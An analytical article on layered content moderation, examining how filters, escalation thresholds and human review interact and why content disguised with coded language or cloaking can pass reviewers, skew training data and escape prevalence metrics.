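# Content made to look harmless to human moderators

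## How does layered moderation work, and what does it assume about reviewers?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images, videos and advertisements on an online platform break its rules or the law, and removing them or limiting their spread. Large platforms do this in layers. Filters, meaning any automated systems that score or match content before a person sees it, check everything users upload. They remove some of it, let most of it through and send uncertain cases to reviewers, the employees and contractors who decide whether an item breaks the rules.

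Some people who post violating content (content that breaks the platform's rules or the law) try to get it past the reviewers as well as the filters. They make it look harmless so that a reviewer who opens it will approve it. This is a different problem from content that slips past software, because it fools the reviewers the platform relies on to correct the software.

### The path of one post

The fullest official account of what happens after someone uploads a video to TikTok is the company's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which it sent to California's attorney general on 1 April 2026.

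Layered moderation starts by matching uploads against known material. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the Internet Watch Foundation compile lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known child sexual abuse images, and TikTok compares uploads with these lists. Other systems look for near-copies of material the platform has already judged. Matching is very good at catching repeats but less reliable when images differ slightly. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives an example with three images: a misleading health headline, a screenshot of it with a menu bar added, and a near-identical picture in which two changed words make the headline true. People can easily tell which headline is true, but a matching system with loose settings deletes the true headline along with the misleading one, and a system with tight settings misses the screenshot.

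A video that matches nothing still has to pass the classifiers, which are models that estimate how likely an item is to break a particular rule. TikTok's classifiers use keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio. At Meta, one model predicts that a post is, for example, hate speech, and separate enforcement software then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a reviewer.

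In its simplest form, that choice depends on two thresholds. The platform removes a post that scores above the upper one, keeps a post that scores below the lower one, and escalates anything in between to a human reviewer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, interpret Facebook's published methods this way. TikTok gives no numbers but describes a similar process, with automatic removal when confidence is high, human review when the filters find only a possible violation, and publication when they find nothing.

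Lykouris and Weng's model gives a reason to send reviewers the posts a filter scores in the middle. Each post has a harm value, positive if the post should be removed and negative if it should stay. The filter can't observe that value and can only estimate the average for posts of the same type. Acting on that average is a mistake when the individual post's value has the opposite sign. If harm is normally distributed with the same spread for every type, these mistakes are most common when the average is close to zero, so human review is most useful there. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports an earlier experiment with a similar result. Sending reviewers the comments a model was least sure about, instead of the ones it scored as most toxic, raised a measure of how efficiently the system used human decisions by more than 30 percentage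 points.

Fixed thresholds don't account for the current length of the review queue or for how much harm varies within a type of post. Two types can have the same average harm, but if one varies far more, it deserves more human attention. Lykouris and Weng propose escalating a post only when the expected harm of leaving it to the filter outweighs the delay to the posts behind it. All such schemes depend on the filter's confidence being informative. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of large language models (LLMs, AI models trained on text that can read a policy and judge content against it), human review helped more when a model's confidence was reliably lower on the items it got wrong. An item that a filter confidently scores as harmless reaches a reviewer only if a user reports it or it becomes popular.

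Once escalated, the video joins a review queue. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe how this worked at Facebook. Each flag or user report creates a job, jobs with similar attributes (language, suspected violation) share a queue, and a reviewer with the right skills takes the job with the highest priority. A job takes anything from a few seconds to many minutes. Meta (2024) sets the order by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of violation. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, give the quantity behind Meta's ranking:

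integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant keeps severe items with small audiences from being ranked last. But severity at this stage is a prediction, and the platform learns the actual severity only from the reviewer. A disguised item that the filter rates as mild is therefore also likely to wait longer.

The reviewer then removes the item, passes it as harmless or hands it to someone else. At TikTok, a video goes live if the reviewer finds no violation. Review can be brief. According to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), it sometimes means "simply looking at a post", while posts that need context go to people with the relevant language or subject expertise. TikTok's software also marks suspicious-looking video frames to show the reviewer where to look.

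An uploader who disagrees with a removal can appeal, and a moderator decides whether to restore the video. Appeals correct only wrongful removals, because an uploader whose disguised video was approved has no reason to appeal. That video gets a second check only if a user reports it or its view count rises enough to trigger one.

A reviewer's verdict also becomes training data, so a single mistake can spread. Avadhanula and colleagues combine many filters into one ranking and weight each filter by how well its scores predicted what reviewers found. Within a given range of scores, the weight is the sum of (score × severity) divided by the sum of (score²). A "harmless" verdict has a severity of zero, so it adds to the bottom of the fraction but not the top, and the weight falls. When a reviewer passes a disguised item, the filter that rightly flagged it therefore counts for slightly less the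 next time. Avadhanula and colleagues did not measure this effect, but it follows from their formula, and their system updates its weights every five minutes.

### Measures and scale

Four measures recur in research on this topic, and an invented example can define them. Suppose a filter sorts 10,000 posts, 100 of which violate the rules, as follows.

| Filter's decision | Posts | Violating posts among them |
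|---|---|---|
| Remove | 50 | 49 |
| Escalate | 150 | 36 |
| Keep | 9,800 | 15 |

Prevalence is the share of items in a set that are violating. Here it is 1% across the platform but 24% in the review queue (36 of 150), so a prevalence figure means little unless the set is specified. Recall is the share of violating items that a system or person catches. The filter removed or escalated 85 of the 100 violating items, so its recall is 85%. Precision is the share of items judged violating that actually are. For the automatic removals, it is 98% (49 of 50). The one harmless post removed is a false alarm.

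Suppose the reviewers judge 40 of the 150 escalated posts to be violating and are right about 30. Their precision is 75%, with ten false alarms. Their recall is 30 out of 36, or 83%, and the six violating posts they missed, which the filter had correctly flagged, are now on the platform with a reviewer's approval. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of performance here, because a filter that kept every post would be right 99% of the time.

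Real prevalence can be much lower. Makhijani and colleagues cite a figure showing that hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020, or about one view in a thousand.

Platforms ration human attention because they receive far more posts than their reviewers can examine. According to Facebook figures cited by Lykouris and Weng, the platform handled 60 billion posts a month in the second quarter of 2023 with about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. Avadhanula and colleagues report that Meta's reviewers examined just over two million items a day in December 2021. The two sets of figures come from different years and may not cover the same services, but together they suggest that reviewers looked at roughly one post in a thousand.

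Those numbers are now out of date. TikTok told California that it was starting to use LLMs in moderation, and during 2026 platforms began giving AI systems more of the work that reviewers used to do. Automation already accounted for most removals. IT-Online reported that TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of uploads, and that automated systems detected and took down 178 million of them. TikTok later reinstated 8.8 million videos, which gives a rough idea of how many it removed by mistake, but there is no comparable record of the violating videos that reviewers approved.

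Similar layers operate outside ordinary posts. According to Global Dating Insights' summary of TikTok's European transparency report for the second half of 2025, automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review. The figure covers advertisements and shop listings as well as videos, live streams and comments. App stores combine automated scans with human review of submitted apps. Companies that run AI chat services score conversations automatically and have staff read some of the flagged ones.

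### What the design takes for granted

Escalation makes sense only if the reviewer can judge a post better than the filter can. Meta says in *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) that reviewers tend to make better decisions than technology when a post is ambiguous, complex or nuanced. The theoretical work assumes more. In Lykouris and Weng's model, a reviewer who examines a post observes its exact harm and reverses the filter's decision if it was wrong. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* includes a measure called Oracle-Model Collaborative Accuracy, in which the oracle stands in for the human reviewer. The working assumption is that a reviewer who looks at an item recognizes what it is.

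The people who run these systems know that reviewers make mistakes. Lykouris and Weng list perfect reviewers among their simplifications and note that Meta's own methods do not require them. Makhijani and colleagues describe a statistical tool at Facebook that estimated how often reviewers erred and combined several verdicts into a more accurate one. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, by Thomas, Kelley and colleagues at Google (2024), treats reviewers' labels as the truth in its experiments but acknowledges that some were wrong. It also proposes a check in which an LLM rates the same item as the reviewer, and if they disagree, the item goes to further reviewers for a majority vote.

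These repairs work well against scattered mistakes. If each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of missing a violation, and their mistakes are independent, the majority misses it less than 3% of the time. Disguised content makes their mistakes correlated. When an item looks harmless to anyone who lacks a certain piece of information, and all three reviewers lack it, they will all make the same mistake however careful they are, and their agreement will make the wrong verdict look more reliable.

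### Fooling filters and fooling people

Much of the writing on how users evade moderation is about text that people read easily but filters misread, with altered spellings as a familiar example. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) use the word "algospeak" for language that users change to get past automated moderation while keeping it clear to a broad audience. Coded language uses words or symbols with a harmless public meaning to hide a second meaning from people outside a group. Fillies and colleagues place the two on one scale. As a writer alters a message further, fewer readers can follow it, and at some point algospeak turns into code. That point depends on how much background the readers share. They tested language models but no human readers, so their work supports the distinction better than it supports any estimate of what people would miss.

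When altered text fools filters but not people, the remedy is a better filter. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested nine existing toxicity detectors on comments altered in nine ways, mostly by changing the spelling. Average accuracy fell by between 14% and 36%, depending on the detector, compared with ordinary text. Training a detector on one kind of alteration did little to help it with the others. Their own system trains on each new kind as it appears, retrains on stored examples of earlier kinds and uses an LLM to infer what the altered text probably meant. Its accuracy fell by about 3%. Some of the problem may be fading, since Fillies and colleagues found that LLM-based detectors had little trouble with common respellings. Until filters improve, escalating to a human reviewer is a sound fallback, because the reviewer can read the altered word.

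Lowering the escalation threshold so that more suspicious items reach reviewers does not solve the problem of disguised content, because the disguise is meant to fool those reviewers. The defence has to change what reviewers know, what they can see or how much surrounding material they get.

The two problems overlap. After the 2021 European football championship final, users posted racist comments about Black players using emojis that were harmless in other settings. Meta's existing filters had not learned the pattern, and a reviewer who did not know the emojis' racist meaning could have passed the comments too. Avadhanula and colleagues report that Meta quickly deployed a filter for posts that combined those emojis with talk of football. Meta could fix its filtering this way only because someone at the company already knew what the emojis meant.

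Disguise takes three main forms. In the first, the reviewer sees the whole item but does not know what it means. A phrase, number or emoji can read as small talk to an outsider and as an insult or an offer to the group that uses it. In the second, the reviewer misses the message because it sits in a part of a picture or a moment of a video that is easy to overlook. In the third, the harm lies outside what the reviewer is shown, so a reviewer can judge everything on the screen correctly and still approve something harmful. For example, a link may lead to a page that changes after approval, or the operator may use cloaking, showing reviewers one version of a page and users another.

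## When does human review undo a correct flag?

A filter can correctly flag a disguised item using evidence the reviewer never sees. For instance, the item may closely resemble material the platform removed earlier, while its text looks like small talk to the reviewer. The filter escalates the item, the reviewer finds nothing wrong and approves it, and it goes online. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable if reviewers can overrule the filter, but that power also lets them restore harmless posts it wrongly flagged. Whether review does more good than harm depends mostly on how well reviewers recognise this kind of content, which platforms find hard to measure.

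### The recall of two layers

Take one kind of violating content. Let *a* be the share that the filter removes automatically, *e* the share it escalates and *h* the reviewers' recall on the escalated items. Then

total recall = *a* + *e* × *h*

The rest stays online because the filter allowed a share 1 − *a* − *e* without human review, and reviewers released a share *e* × (1 − *h*) that the filter had correctly flagged.

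An invented example shows how differently one system can treat open and disguised violations. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts, of which 4,500 are open violations, 500 are disguised violations and 995,000 are harmless. The filter removes 60% of the open violations and escalates 30% to reviewers, who recognise 90% of those. It removes 5% of the disguised violations and escalates 45%, and reviewers recognise 30% of those. For simplicity, the filter removes no harmless posts itself, but it escalates 1% of them, and reviewers wrongly remove 5% of those.

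| | Openly violating | Disguised | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | 4,500 | 500 | 995,000 |
| Filter removes | 2,700 | 25 | 0 |
| Filter keeps | 450 | 250 | 985,050 |
| Filter escalates | 1,350 | 225 | 9,950 |
| Reviewers remove | 1,215 | about 67 | about 500 |
| Reviewers release | 135 | about 158 | about 9,450 |

Total recall is 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 87% for open violations and 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 18.5% for disguised ones. Reviewers released about 158 of the 225 disguised posts that the filter had correctly flagged. These errors are hard to see in the overall figures because disguised posts are few. The system removes 80% of all violating posts, and reviewers recognise 81% of those in their queue.

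The filter and the reviewers together miss 20% of violating posts. The filter leaves up 14% of all violating posts, and these get no second check because reviewers see only what the filter escalates. Reviewers then miss 19% of the violating posts they see. Multiplying the two miss rates would give less than 3%, but that calculation suits a system in which every post goes through both checks and either one can remove it.

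Even if people reviewed every post, 66.5% of disguised posts would survive, because the filter fails to remove 95% of them and reviewers miss 70% of those. Using the reviewers' average miss rate of 19% would wrongly predict that about 18% survive. That average applies only if the posts that get past the filter are no harder for reviewers than other posts, and people who disguise content try to make them harder.

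The formula also puts a ceiling on what a better filter can achieve. If the filter escalated every disguised post it did not remove, total recall would reach only 33.5%. Doubling the reviewers' recall from 30% to 60% would bring it to 32% without adding a single post to the queue. (Both calculations treat reviewer recall as fixed, although people tend to miss more when violations are rare.)

If the platform skipped human review and deleted everything the filter escalated, it would catch 50% of disguised posts instead of 18.5%, and 90% of open violations instead of 87%. It would also delete 9,950 harmless posts instead of about 500. Human review therefore saves roughly 32 harmless posts from deletion for each violating post it releases. Few people would give that up to catch mild rule-breaking, but some would to catch content that can lead to someone's death. *The Enforcement and Feasibility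 of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), an outside study of Twitter, found a similar tradeoff. In every language it covered, fully automated moderation would have either removed a great deal of harmless speech or missed a substantial share of the hate.

### Spending scarce reviewer time

That study found filters more useful for ranking posts, so that reviewers see the most likely violations first. But when it simulated filters and reviewers working together, the number of reviewers that platforms report was too small to reduce exposure to hate by much. Any rule for escalating posts must therefore also ration reviewers' time, and Lykouris and Weng give the most detailed theory of how to do that well.

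In their model, the filter provisionally keeps or removes each new post, then determines whether it enters the review queue. Each post has a lifetime, the period during which people would look at it. Leaving up a violating post causes harm throughout that period, and taking down a harmless one loses the value it would have had. Reversing a wrong decision prevents only the harm or loss that would occur in the rest of the lifetime, so a review after the lifetime ends has no benefit.

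They illustrate congestion with a platform that receives one post per period and has one reviewer, who takes two periods on average to finish a post. If the filter escalates nothing, every post carries its full risk of error. If it escalates everything, the queue grows by about one post every two periods, and posts at the back soon expire before anyone reaches them. Escalating about half is sensible, but a fixed threshold cannot do that here. All the posts are of the same type and get the same score, so the threshold escalates all of them or none.

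Real posts and workloads both vary more than this. A threshold that suits a quiet hour sends reviewers too many posts in a busy one. If the platform sets the threshold for busy hours, reviewers sit idle in quiet hours while mistakes they could have corrected go unreviewed.

Lykouris and Weng's rule adjusts to the queue as it stands. The filter escalates a post when

β × *r* × ℓ ≥ *Q*

Here *r* is the expected loss per period from relying on the filter's best guess, ℓ is the post's lifetime, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β sets how much queueing the platform will tolerate. When the queue is short, the system sends a post for review even if the risk of error is modest. As the queue lengthens, the system admits only posts with a larger expected loss, which also keeps the queue below a known limit. Reviewers next see a post from the type with the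 longest queue, adjusted for how quickly they can handle that type.

They judge the rule by its average excess loss over a benchmark that has equally limited reviewer time but never makes escalated posts wait. Under a fixed threshold, the excess can grow in proportion to the longest post lifetime. Under their rule, for a given number of post types, it grows no faster than the square root of that lifetime, so a lifetime 100 times longer means at most about 10 times the excess. They also prove that, in general, no fixed deterministic policy can improve on that square-root growth. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, uses a more realistic benchmark, the best policy that faces the same queue, and counts reviewing and waiting as losses.

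A second difficulty is selective sampling. The filter learns from reviewers' verdicts, but only on the posts it escalates. Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which half of all text posts are harmful and 95% of videos are. The text posts have much longer lifetimes and arrive first, so they fill the queue. A seemingly sensible learning rule then never sends a video to a reviewer, because more text than video is always waiting. With no verdicts on videos, the filter keeps estimating their average harm at zero and leaves them all up. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, reviewers saw no videos. The remedy is to hold one place at the front of the queue for a post whose type has had too few reviews for the filter to judge it reliably, even when that post alone would not justify a review.

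Disguised content could easily be neglected in this way, because a filter that rates it harmless never gets a reviewer's verdict to the contrary. But the remedy works only if reviewers' verdicts are correct, which the model always assumes. Some of Lykouris and Weng's conclusions hold without that assumption. Even if reviewers make mistakes, queues grow and posts expire, fixed thresholds adapt badly to a changing workload, and a type of content that nobody reviews produces no labels.

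The value of a review is another matter. Let *H* be the average harm done if the platform keeps every post of some type, and *B* the average benefit lost if it removes them all. The filter should remove the type when *H* is larger than *B*. The loss from doing so is *B*, and a perfect reviewer would eliminate it. A reviewer with recall *h* and false-alarm rate *f* leaves a loss of (1 − *h*) × *H* + *f* × *B*. Review therefore makes matters worse than leaving the removal in place whenever

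(1 − *h*) × *H* > (1 − *f*) × *B*

Lykouris and Weng do not derive this condition, but it follows from their definitions if reviewers can err and do so as often on severe items as on mild ones. The invented reviewers above wrongly remove 5% of harmless posts. Their recall is 90% on open violations, where review backfires only if *H* is more than 9.5 times *B*. On disguised content their recall falls to 30%, and review backfires once *H* is more than 1.36 times *B*. For nearly every type of disguised content that the filter is right to remove, it is therefore better to skip human review.

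The performance guarantee also no longer holds, because its benchmark counts every escalated post as fully corrected. The remedy for neglected types fails as well. More reviews reduce the uncertainty in the filter's estimate, even if the estimate is wrong because reviewers keep calling a harmful type harmless.

### Escalating what the model doubts

Much recent work tries to escalate the items an AI model is most likely to get wrong, so that fewer reviews are needed without letting more errors through.

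Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small second model to predict when an LLM moderator has made a mistake. It uses the probabilities the LLM gave to each possible answer, the confidence the LLM stated in words, and whether the LLM answered that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. That last signal is meant to help send cases with thin evidence to a senior reviewer and gaps in the policy to the people who write the rules. They tested the second model with up to nine LLMs on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The best result was with GPT-4o mini on text, where it escalated 148 of roughly 900 decisions, compared with 331 for the best of three simple confidence measures. On video the gains were uneven, and some LLMs showed none.

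The savings are smaller than reported. Bachar and colleagues put the cost for GPT-4o mini at $38, against $127 for trusting the LLM every time. Their formula leaves out the cost of any mistake that reaches a reviewer and then also subtracts that cost, so it counts each catch twice. If each catch is counted once, the scores they report imply a cost of around $120.

They also assume that reviewers catch every mistake that reaches them. Their set-up makes the penalty for a review 0.64 times the penalty for an uncorrected mistake, so escalation is worthwhile only if it leads to a correction at least 64% of the time. If reviewers recognised 30% of disguised posts, escalation would not be worthwhile even if the LLM were wrong about every post it escalated.

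*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from past verdicts how an AI's judgments tend to differ from people's, and corrects new judgments accordingly. It accepts a corrected judgment only if its confidence clears a threshold, and sends the rest to a person. The threshold is based on earlier reviewed items and adjusts as the system learns. An operator picks a tolerable error rate, say 5%, and the system guarantees in theory that the probability of a wrong final decision is no higher. The system was tested with eight existing detectors on AI-written responses that people had labelled for hate speech. The detectors' own error rates ranged from 14.5% to 44.7%. With a 5% target, the system sent between 16% and 30% of items to a person, about a third to a half as many as a standard method that calibrates the detector's confidence without correcting its judgments.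 Measured error was between 3.7% and 5.3%.

Zhang and colleagues count a decision as wrong when it differs from the human label. They assume that the reviewer is always right, so escalated items contribute no error to their results. If reviewers mislabel some items, the true error rate can be as high as the promised rate plus the rate of human mistakes. Learning from reviewers adds a further risk, because the system applies each verdict to similar items and escalates fewer items as its confidence grows. With one detector, Perspective, it sent 41% of the first 500 items to a person and 17% of the last 500. This drop is the intended benefit when the verdicts are sound, but when reviewers repeatedly pass items with the same disguise, the system learns to treat such items as harmless and stops sending them for review.

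Disagreement between models is another possible signal. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) gave five copies of one LLM different instructions, for example to focus on harm, free expression or the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a comment and explained why, and the paper measured how similar the explanations were. It focuses mainly on comments where the copies gave similar reasons but reached different decisions, which may indicate a clash of values that a better model would not settle.

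The method was tested on how well it could identify the quarter of comments on which annotators disagreed most, using 1,000 comments from a hate-speech collection that preserves each human annotator's rating. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.68 for measuring only how far the explanations diverged. It had no advantage when all five copies had the same instructions.

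Using annotators' disagreement as the target is a problem for disguised content. A comment that fools every annotator produces no disagreement, so the test counts leaving it alone as correct. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that disagreement only stands in for the need for review, and that the copies share one model and may share its blind spots. When the copies agreed on a decision, people tended to agree more too, especially if the copies had given different reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, human disagreement averaged 0.34 on the 197 comments where the copies reached the same decision for different reasons, 0.59 on the 41 where their reasons were also similar, and 0.73 or more where the copies did not agree on a decision.

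Under all of these methods, a filter does not escalate the mistakes it makes with high confidence, and Bachar and colleagues' results show how common those can be. For each LLM, their video test contained 45 mistakes among about 300 decisions. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the simplest confidence measure sent seven videos to reviewers, so at least 38 of the 45 mistakes never reached a reviewer. The trained predictor sent 15, which left at least 30. Asking the LLMs to reason step by step before answering did not help, because it raised their confidence without making that confidence more informative. The LLMs tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and the confidence of newer ones may be a better guide to their mistakes. But a good disguise gives content a plausible innocent reading, and nothing in that reading would lower the confidence of a model that accepts it.

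### When verdicts become training data

A reviewer's mistake can shift the weights given to different filters and also affect how the filters are trained. Meta uses every reviewer decision to train its technology, so a mistake can change how a filter scores the next similar item.

In the invented example, reviewers label about 67 of the 225 disguised posts they see as violating and 158 as harmless. Suppose the filter has found a pattern that only disguised violations share. A filter that fits the reviewers' verdicts perfectly will give posts with this pattern a 30% chance of violating, when the true figure is 100%. If some harmless posts share the pattern, the estimate falls further. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the mistakes are all violations labeled harmless, so they don't cancel out.

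The lower score then means that reviewers see fewer disguised posts. Suppose that after retraining, the filter removes none of these posts automatically and escalates 30% of them instead of 45%. Total recall drops from 18.5% to 9%, and reviewers give verdicts on 150 disguised posts instead of 225. Because of this selective sampling, each round of retraining leaves reviewers fewer chances to recognise the pattern and correct the labels, and they have no chances if the score falls below the lower threshold.

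This can look like progress to the platform, because when a reviewer releases an item, people naturally assume the filter raised a false alarm. Engineers who want to save reviewers' time will look for patterns that often lead to escalation but seldom to removal, and disguised content is one such pattern. In the example, reviewers uphold 90% of the filter's flags on open violations and 30% of those on disguised ones. The lower figure looks like a fault in the filter, although all the flags on disguised violations were correct.

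How strong this effect is on a real platform depends on details missing from Meta's description, such as how much weight a single verdict carries and whether old verdicts stay in the training data after someone discovers the disguise. A platform that learns what a phrase or symbol means can relabel the posts it released. Until it does, the mistaken verdicts remain in the data and can't be distinguished from correct ones.

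### What prevalence figures leave out

Platforms have a measure, prevalence, that is supposed to show what their moderation missed. Facebook (2021) called it the company's most important metric because it captures the violating content that people see "because we missed it". Facebook first published a prevalence figure for hate speech in 2020. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) explains that the company took a sample of content people had seen and had reviewers in different languages and regions label what broke the rules.

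The method has changed little since, judging by Meta's *Prevalence*, a description last updated in March 2025. Staff sample views, so widely seen posts count for more. They examine the whole post even if the viewer saw only part of it. For some kinds of violation they sample more heavily where violations are more likely, and for very rare kinds they publish only an upper limit on prevalence. The figures cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views and leave out private messages.

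Sampling of this kind can include posts that every filter rated harmless and no user reported, so the estimate can count harmful posts the filters missed, provided the labellers recognise them. Meta acknowledges that labellers make mistakes in both directions, and says that it may therefore have two people label a sample, with a third to break ties. The range it publishes, such as 0.18% to 0.20%, reflects only sampling uncertainty. If all the labellers fail to recognise a disguise, the estimate is lower but the range is no wider.

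Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give a formula for the effect of such mistakes, based on their work at Pinterest:

measured prevalence = *r* × θ + *f* × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true prevalence, *r* is the labeller's recall and *f* is the share of harmless items that the labeller wrongly marks as violating. When violations are rare, *f* affects the estimate far more than *r* does. If true prevalence is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, the measured prevalence is about twice the true one. A published estimate can therefore be too high overall and still miss most of the disguised content.

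In the invented example, 585 open violations and about 408 disguised ones remain online after moderation. Disguised posts made up 10% of the violating uploads but make up 41% of the violating posts still online, because moderation removed most of the others. If every post gets the same number of views, true prevalence is 0.10%. Labellers who had the same skills as the reviewers and raised no false alarms would estimate it at 0.065%, and only 19% of the violations they found would be disguised.

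Trends in the measured amount can also mislead. Suppose everyone who posts open violations switches to a disguise that reviewers and labellers recognise only 5% of the time, while the filter treats their posts like the disguised posts above. The share of their posts that stays online would rise about sevenfold, but the measured amount would fall by 60%, and a platform that relied on it would report a success.

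At Pinterest, an LLM now does the labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that this is about 15 times faster than an all-human process and costs less than a tenth as much, which makes daily estimates possible. To find enough rare violations, the system samples widely viewed and risky-looking items more often, then reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Every item has some chance of being selected, but few of those the filters rate safest will be selected on any given day.

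Before using the LLM's labels for a policy, Pinterest compares them with labels from specialists and with the majority vote of three people. Dobi and colleagues also describe a standard correction that recovers true prevalence from the measured figure, provided *r* and *f* are known. But they estimate *r* by comparing the LLM with people. If the people do not recognise a disguise and the LLM also misses it, the LLM is counted as correct, and the correction does not account for the missed content. If the LLM does recognise the disguise, its correct flag is counted as a false alarm. The team tunes the LLM's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, so it could tune them to suppress such flags.

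Other published measures cover less. Meta also estimates precision, by sampling content it has acted on and labelling it again. This can reveal harmless posts that Meta wrongly removed, but the sample excludes violating posts that a reviewer released. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues take this to mean that prevalence captures things that reports miss. Reports may also capture things that prevalence misses, since the target of a coded insult may understand it when a labeller does not.

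Outside audits have mostly examined the measurement method. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes an advisory group that received confidential details of how the company sampled, labelled and measured violations, and assessed whether its enforcement figures were accurate and meaningful. Such a review can find a biased sample or a faulty calculation. To find disguised content, an auditor would have to relabel part of the sample with people who know things the original labellers did not, such as how a particular group talks, or start from posts whose meaning a criminal investigation has already established.

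## Can reviewers recognise coded language?

A reviewer can recognise a coded expression by already knowing the code or by working it out from the surrounding conversation. How often reviewers do either is unknown. No study turned up that gave trained reviewers posts with established coded meanings and counted how many they caught. The available evidence is less direct, and much of it comes from software tests and research on how much people disagree about hateful posts in general. It also includes two cases in which Meta had to account for posts that its reviewers left up.

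### One wording, two audiences

Coded expressions are older than social media, and researchers who study them in politics call them dogwhistles. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, draw on earlier research in linguistics to explain how they work. A speaker's choice of words conveys a message and also hints at what sort of person is speaking. Insiders use the hint to work out a second meaning, while outsiders take the words at face value. The paper's main example is "cosmopolitan", which means worldly to most people but which some antisemites use to mean Jewish. A politician who attacks a "cosmopolitan elite" can please those antisemites without alarming anyone else, and can insist on the ordinary meaning if someone objects.

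The ordinary meaning of a coded term also makes a post harder to remove, because the reviewer has to justify removal with something beyond the words, such as who is speaking or what the post replies to.

Mendelsohn and colleagues sorted these expressions by what they hide. Some only signal to insiders that the speaker is one of them and leave the message unchanged. Others carry a hidden meaning, often by standing in for the name of a group. A stand-in may draw on a stereotype, as "cosmopolitan" does, or on the name of a person the speaker treats as typical of the group. Stand-ins that only sound similar to the group's name or are chosen arbitrarily are common when people are trying to get past moderation. A well-read outsider has some chance of guessing a code based on a stereotype, but a reviewer usually needs to learn an arbitrary one from someone who knows it.

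They also compiled a glossary of 340 expressions in English, mostly from the United States, with an explanation and a real example of each. They drew on academic papers, journalism and public wikis, so the glossary covers codes that outsiders had already exposed, and exposure can stop a code from working. In the 1988 US presidential campaign, a television advertisement supporting George Bush featured Willie Horton, a Black convict who had committed violent crimes while on leave from prison. It appealed to white voters' racial fears without mentioning race, until critics publicly called it racist. In congressional speeches, mainly very conservative politicians used Horton's name in 1988, but more liberal ones soon began using it too, and it no longer worked as a code. A glossary therefore needs constant updating, and the people who know the newest codes have little reason to help.

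To test how software handles coded expressions, Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 hateful sentences with a gap where the target's name would go. They filled the gap with the group's ordinary name, a slur or a coded expression, and scored the resulting 7,665 sentences with Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity scorer. On average, the coded versions scored as less toxic than the others, although the rest of the sentence was the same. Sentences with slurs also scored lower than those with ordinary names, perhaps because Perspective did not recognise some slurs as referring to a group. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, similarly found that the services relied heavily on group names and so missed coded hate that left the names out.

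The experiment provides less evidence about people. Its sentences were openly hostile apart from the missing name, so a reviewer who did not know the code would still have seen that the writer was attacking somebody. But a coded post written to pass human review can be mild throughout.

### Finding and decoding new terms

Software might help reviewers keep up by spotting new codes as they appear. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving each system a fifth of the known coded terms in a collection of posts and having it search for the rest. The easiest of their three collections held 16,000 Reddit posts, all containing a coded term. The second held about 300,000 posts from Gab, a network popular with the far right. The third was meant to resemble an ordinary platform and held seven million tweets, six million of them with no known coded term.

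The researchers scored the systems from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. It gives precision more weight so that the people checking the suggestions have fewer wrong ones to review. The best existing method scored 5.9 on Reddit, 1.9 on Gab and 2.5 on Twitter. The researchers' own system, EarShot, finds posts similar to those that contain known codes, then uses a language model or a keyword extractor to pick out candidate terms. It scored 23.3, 5.7 and 4.6 on the same three platforms.

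On Twitter, the best-scoring version of EarShot was right about one suggestion in ten but found only 1.5% of the hidden terms. Another version found 60% of them, but fewer than one in 100 of its suggestions matched a term in the glossary, though some of the rest may have been real codes that the glossary lacked. The systems had most trouble with emojis, recent coinages and phrases that people mostly use innocently. These are also the kinds of term reviewers need the most help with, so a discovery tool of this quality would mainly give them a long list to check.

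A term is easier to decode once someone has noticed that it is coded. In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early LLM, what various coded terms meant. It gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers when they provided no hint, and in 54.3% when they defined dogwhistles and asked what the term "secretly" meant.

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, went further, using 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. Doctoral researchers who specialise in these groups went through 3,050 candidate words from each forum and marked those that would suggest the user was a member. The best of seven LLMs then tried to reproduce their verdicts. On F1, a measure that balances precision and recall, it scored 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront.

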